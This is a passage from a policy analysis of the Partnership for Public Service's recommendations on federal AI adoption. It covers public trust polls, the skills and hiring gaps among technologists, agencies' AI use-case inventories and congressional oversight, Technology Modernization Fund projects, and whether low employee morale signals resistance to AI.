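By spring 2026 the total had dropped to 27%, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*. This figure probably comes from a March and April poll of 1,000 adults, which had a margin of error of 3.1 points according to Federal News Network's *The public’s opinion of civil servants continues to climb* (2026). If so, the six-point fall is more than chance would usually produce. The Partnership's 2026 post has no breakdown by party. It also gives trust in 2022 as 40%, while the 2025 report gives 35%, so comparisons with 2022 need some caution.

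Other polls also found low trust in 2026. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports that Gallup's measures of trust in the government's handling of domestic and international problems both reached record lows. Yet the public's opinion of government employees improved. *Trust in government is sinking* (Newhouse, 2026) covers a survey in which a record 65% said most civil servants were competent.

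The Partnership's published survey results for 2025 and 2026 include no question about AI. They measure trust in the government, which may differ from trust in its use of AI. Someone who distrusts the president may still be happy for a federal agency to sort its mail with software.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, asked about governments' use of AI in its 2026 survey. The Australian Government's *New OECD survey shows highest ever levels of trust* reports that Australia scored above the OECD average on six measures of confidence in AI. The United States did not take part, so the survey does not cover Americans' views. The Partnership had already copied the OECD's question about trust in government to compare results, and it could do the same with the questions about AI.

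### Does transparency raise trust?

Both the 2019 report and the brief by Byers assume that people will trust government AI more if agencies are open about it. Neither includes evidence from people who received an explanation. The Houston case shows that secrecy can lead to a lawsuit, but teachers who lost their jobs might have distrusted the software even if they had seen the formula.

The trust polls cannot show whether openness about AI raises trust either. Republicans' trust quadrupled in a year, and nothing agencies disclosed about AI could plausibly explain that. Over a longer period, Gallup has also found that people trust the government much more when their own party holds the presidency. Any effect of openness about AI would be far too small to see in these numbers. The OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026) argues that using evidence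 better and responding to the public can strengthen trust, but it does not test the effect of transparency about AI.

An agency's own explanations may also not persuade everyone. In a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC (2026), a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, only 44% of adults had at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies. Over two years, the share fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats and rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans. Vince Dorie, a data scientist at the nonprofit Code for America, told Byers that agencies should explain how they evaluated a tool and what standard it met, rather than how the algorithm works. This seems more useful to the public, and it would be more convincing if someone outside the agency had checked the evaluation.

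To test this properly, an agency could randomly choose which applicants receive an explanation with their decision, then ask all applicants how much they trust the decision. It should also run a simulated version that includes some wrong decisions, to see whether the explanation helps people notice them. A good explanation should make people trust an unreliable tool less.

The case for transparency is stronger when the aim is to find mistakes. If NASA had not been required to publish its inventory, FedScoop could not have seen that the agency's independent review was unfinished.

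## Filling skills gaps and keeping Congress informed

Agencies need staff who understand an AI tool well enough to test it, explain its results and overrule it. In *More Than Meets AI*, the Partnership for Public Service concluded that much of the federal workforce lacked the technical and data skills to do this. It did not expect everyone to learn programming. Timothy Persons, GAO's chief scientist, said, for example, that a nurse at the Department of Veterans Affairs does not need to write code but should understand how a robot gets the right drug from the dispensary.

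The evidence for the gap was indirect. Only 53.3% of federal employees were satisfied with the training for their current job, 12.7 percentage points below the private sector. This figure covers all training, so it shows that agencies trained people poorly, but not how many lacked AI skills. Jeff Neal of the consulting firm ICF also cited a 2018 study in which many federal managers said their agency had not trained them on technology it had bought.

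### What became of the 2019 proposals

The Partnership asked OMB and Congress to fund AI training and asked OPM to consider creating an occupational series for AI. It also wanted a central team of AI specialists, modeled on the U.S. Digital Service (the government's in-house technology consultancy), to help agencies with projects. Easier hiring rules would let the team recruit people from companies for limited periods.

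The government acted on parts of all three. According to Brookings, Congress used a 2022 defense law to create an occupational series for data science, which is close to what the Partnership wanted but not specific to AI. The Biden administration began a hiring surge under an October 2023 executive order. Officials expected to hire about 250 people by summer 2024 and planned to hire 500 more over the following year. The second Trump administration then announced the U.S. Tech Force, which recruits technologists for two years and is the closest match to the time-limited jobs the Partnership proposed.

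Training is probably the weakest of the three. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing and shared services for agencies, offers AI courses, but Brookings found that busy employees have little incentive to take them. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* quotes Kris Saling, a technology chief in the Army's personnel office, as saying the Army had not worked out "how to rapidly train people how to use it responsibly."

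It is hard to say how much credit the Partnership deserves for any of this. A bill before Congress already included an AI series when the Partnership endorsed the idea, and both parties wanted more technologists in government.

In 2023 the Partnership for Public Service filed comments on OMB's draft AI rules, asking for a distinct workforce strategy. In 2024 it sent letters to House and Senate committees that were holding hearings on an AI-ready workforce and on using AI to improve customer service. According to its timeline, the letters covered recruiting AI talent, collecting data safely and coordinating AI with customer service work.

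Federal leaders surveyed by the Partnership for Public Service in 2024 said their agencies lacked the leadership, strategy, funding, tools and talent for "safe and sophisticated AI programs." Without a sample size or percentages, Congress could not tell which shortage was most common or which to address first. The original post's count of 18 career fields is more likely to be right than the timeline's eight, because it comes from the staff who reported the survey.

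### Planning for a smaller workforce

The January 2026 brief, *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies*, is more useful to lawmakers because it sets them specific tasks, the first of which is to find out which technical staff agencies have and need. The Partnership for Public Service argued that Congress gets too little information about hiring problems and talent gaps, and that agencies have long struggled to identify their own needs. The 2025 staff cuts made this worse. Nearly every member of the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon team that built software for urgent problems, resigned that April.

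The Partnership wanted congressional committees to ask each agency how the 2025 departures had affected its technical workforce and how many technical jobs it would need to fill over the next two years. Agencies would also explain how AI would change their work and how they would train employees to oversee it.

GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that nearly 378,000 people left 22 major agencies in 2025, while those agencies hired about 127,000, or roughly one person for every three who left. By January 2026, their combined workforce had shrunk by more than 11%. The Department of Homeland Security lost about 1% of its staff and the Department of Education more than 45%. These figures exclude the Small Business Administration and the U.S. Agency for International Development, which gave GAO no data, so the full losses were larger.

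These totals do not show how many technologists left, but Brookings found that at least a quarter of the AI-specific job listings since 2016 dated from 2024 or later. Many of the people hired for those jobs would still have been on probation in early 2025, which made them easier to dismiss.

Since January 2026, OPM has published monthly workforce data on a new website, and in May it added a tool for building custom tables. This should give Congress some of the data it lacked. But it cannot replace the plans the Partnership asked for, because AI specialists work in several occupational series, including broad ones such as program analysis. Only the agencies can say which employees in those series understand AI and how many more they need.

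### Hiring and paying technologists

The second task is to fix hiring. The Partnership for Public Service argued that personnel offices often lack the capacity to recruit technologists, and that the system for classifying and paying federal jobs was designed in the 1940s for clerical work. The Chance to Compete Act of 2024 already requires agencies to assess applicants' technical skills rather than rely on applicants' own ratings. The Partnership wanted Congress to make sure agencies had money for those assessments. It also asked for pay that reflects the market for each occupation, faster security clearances and easier movement between government and private jobs.

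AI hiring has since fallen. Brookings counted 318 technical job listings that mentioned AI skills in 2024, up from 184 in 2021. From the start of 2025 to March 10, 2026, it found only 160 listings for full-time jobs that required AI expertise. The monthly average fell from about 26 to about 11, although the two counts may define AI jobs slightly differently. Some recent listings for jobs meant to speed up AI adoption did not mention AI, so suitable people may not have applied.

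Brookings's findings also suggest that pay may not be the main problem. Of the technical listings with an identifiable pay scale, 60% were at grades that start at around $100,000 and rise to just under $190,000, which is high for the federal government. Current and former employees told Brookings that the lack of promotion opportunities was a bigger obstacle than pay. The Partnership's pay reform would still help agencies recruit, but it would do less to keep people who can advance only by leaving. The Tech Force also does less for retention, since its members serve only two years.

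### Reporting to Congress

The third task is to keep Congress better informed about agencies' use of AI. The Partnership for Public Service considered the annual inventories too slow for oversight. A tool that an agency launches just after filing its inventory could run for almost a year before it appears in one, and a three-month pilot could begin and end without appearing. The delay matters most to the members of Congress who control spending, because they want to know whether a pilot worked before they pay to expand it.

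The Partnership recommended that committees invite agencies to brief them early and often, instead of relying on mandatory reports that are out of date when they arrive. It also warned against placing an "undue burden" on agencies. More frequent reports could do that, because answering requests takes time, often from the same technical staff who are in short supply. The Partnership also wanted each relevant committee to have at least one staff member or fellow with hands-on AI experience, who could ask better questions.

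Private briefings would be faster than a published inventory, but agencies would have an incentive to present their successes, and the public would usually learn less. It might be better to keep the inventory and also require agencies to file a short notice whenever they launch, substantially change or abandon a high-impact use. This would add little work, because high-impact uses made up only about 12% of the 2025 inventory.

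The inventories also need careful reading. Burgan, a reporter at the technology news site MeriTalk, covered the first count for 2024, which included 37 agencies. A later count included 41. Depending on which one is the starting point, growth to 2025 looks very different:

| 2024 count | Agencies | Use cases in 2024 | Use cases in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 37 | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105.5% |
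| Later | 41 | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69.3% |

The later count is the better comparison because it is more complete and because 41 agencies also reported in 2025. Using the first count makes late reporting look like growth. The first count also included fewer uses that could affect people's rights or safety, 227 compared with the 351 Brookings found in the fuller inventory.

Even 69% may overstate the growth in actual use, because OMB clarified its reporting instructions in both 2024 and 2025. Some agencies also listed statistical programming languages as AI, occasionally more than once, while others left them out. A tool like the State Department's chatbot, which is available to roughly 100,000 employees, can count as one use case, the same as a program that a single office is testing. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status in 2025 were at the pilot stage or earlier.

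The totals also exclude much of the government's AI. They don't cover the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, and other agencies can leave out national security systems and research projects. The inventories omit AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. More than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some required information about how the agency was managing risks. Two Justice Department offices listed what seems to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one called it high-impact.

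A congressional committee could learn more if agencies added a few details about their AI uses than if they reported the total more often. Each use needs a permanent ID number, so that staff can follow it from year to year, and an indication of how many people it affects. For pilots, agencies should also report what they expected and what happened.

### Paying for modernization

The last task is to provide steady funding for replacing old computer systems, which often cannot share data or support AI. The Partnership for Public Service asked Congress to support flexible funding such as the Technology Modernization Fund. Agencies apply to this fund for individual projects and usually have to repay the money from later savings or budgets. By December 2024, the fund had allocated more than $1 billion to 63 projects at 34 agencies.

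Its funding has been unsteady. Congress let the fund's authority lapse for two months, then renewed it only until September 2026. In *Pass S.3306/H.R.2985*, the Federation of American Scientists urged lawmakers to pass a bipartisan bill that would reauthorize the fund before that deadline. Congress instead gave it another short extension in a stopgap spending bill, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. The House passed the stopgap bill 370 to 48, according to Edwards (2026) in *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*. Unless Congress acts again, the fund will have to stop making new investments on December 11, 2026.

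The fund has used the time it had. Will (2026), in *New TMF investments*, describes four projects announced that fall, worth about $83.4 million in all:

| Department | Project | Amount | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Replace an old payroll system | $52.3 million | Lower costs and less risk of missed paychecks |
| State | AI agents for help desks, research and planning | $17.3 million | More than 100,000 staff hours saved a year |
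| Agriculture | Combine ten environmental review systems | $10 million | 1.8 million staff hours saved a year |
| Transportation | Sort complaints about airlines | $3.8 million | Complaint trends identified up to 80% faster |

The payroll project takes up 63% of the money, which supports the Partnership's argument that agencies have to replace old systems before they can make full use of AI. Few programmers still know the old payroll code, and hundreds of thousands of federal employees depend on it to be paid.

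The benefits are forecasts, and Congress should question them. For example, the fund expects the State Department's project to save about $20 million worth of time in its second year. If that represents 100,000 hours, each hour is worth $200. The top salary in the job listings Brookings studied works out to about $91 an hour. Benefits and other costs would account for some of the difference, and the project may save more than 100,000 hours, but the department should explain the calculation. A committee staff member with AI experience could ask about it in a briefing.

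### How others received the work

The January brief seems to have attracted little public attention. Parts of its agenda have support in Congress, including a bill to renew the fund, but no committee appears to have publicly adopted its list of tasks. The press has paid more attention to the Partnership's surveys of federal employees than to its AI recommendations.

Brookings published the most useful comparison in April 2026. It cited the Partnership's *AI Use Case Showcase* as a good way for agencies to learn from one another and used its categories for large, midsize and small agencies, but did not draw on the January brief. Even so, both organizations wanted more technical staff, better training and continued support for the Technology Modernization Fund.

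They disagree mainly about information, as Brookings wanted OMB to improve the public inventories, while the Partnership put more weight on briefings for Congress. Brookings also discussed two obstacles that the Partnership's brief barely mentioned: agencies' aversion to risk and the public's distrust of AI. Brookings's evidence is stronger because it counted job listings and use cases and reported how many people it interviewed (11, from eight agencies). The Partnership was more specific about what congressional committees should do.

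### Does low morale mean resistance to AI?

In April 2026, GovExec's *Federal workforce trauma is creating a stumbling block for AI adoption* used the Partnership's 2025 employee survey to argue that federal workers resist AI. Under the heading "Employees are not open to AI," it cited the survey's 11,083 responses and the collapse in morale, then relied on research about other workplaces to conclude that disengaged employees do not support AI.

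The survey found very low morale. The Partnership for Public Service reported an engagement and satisfaction score of 32 out of 100, and 58.2% of respondents said their engagement had worsened since late 2024. The Partnership's press release did not mention AI, but Friedman had reported in *Amid Data Gap, an Alternative to FEVS Emerges for Federal Employees*, before the survey opened, that some of its 23 questions would be about AI.

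The Partnership for Public Service asked employees how prepared their work unit was, in terms of knowledge, to use AI tools, and reported the result near the end of *Federal Public Service in Peril*. The result was 32.8%, apparently the share who answered positively, and the Partnership concluded that employees were mostly unprepared. The commentator did not cite this question, although it was more relevant than the morale scores. It would not have proved the point either, because a team can be eager to use AI without any training, or know a lot about it and refuse to use it.

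The sample is another reason for caution. OPM had canceled its own annual survey, so the Partnership had no official list of employees to contact. It publicized the survey through unions, professional associations, newsletters and social media, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. People who were angry about the cuts may have been more likely to respond. The Partnership weighted the responses to make them more representative, according to its *2025 Public Service Viewpoint Survey Methodology*. Weighting can correct for too many responses from one agency, but not for too many unhappy people within each agency.

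Employees may also have practical reasons for not using AI. OPM's *Time for a check up* describes a survey of the agency's staff in which the barriers to using AI more included lack of time and worries about privacy, security and the accuracy of results. The survey covers only one agency, but employees who lack time need a different response from those who are hostile to the technology.

To find out whether low morale causes resistance to AI, the Partnership would need to ask employees whether they want to use it for particular tasks. It could then compare engaged and disengaged people who do similar work and have similar training. It scheduled its next survey for October 14 to December 4, 2026. The *2026 Public Service Viewpoint Survey* page lists workload, leadership and performance among its topics, but not AI.
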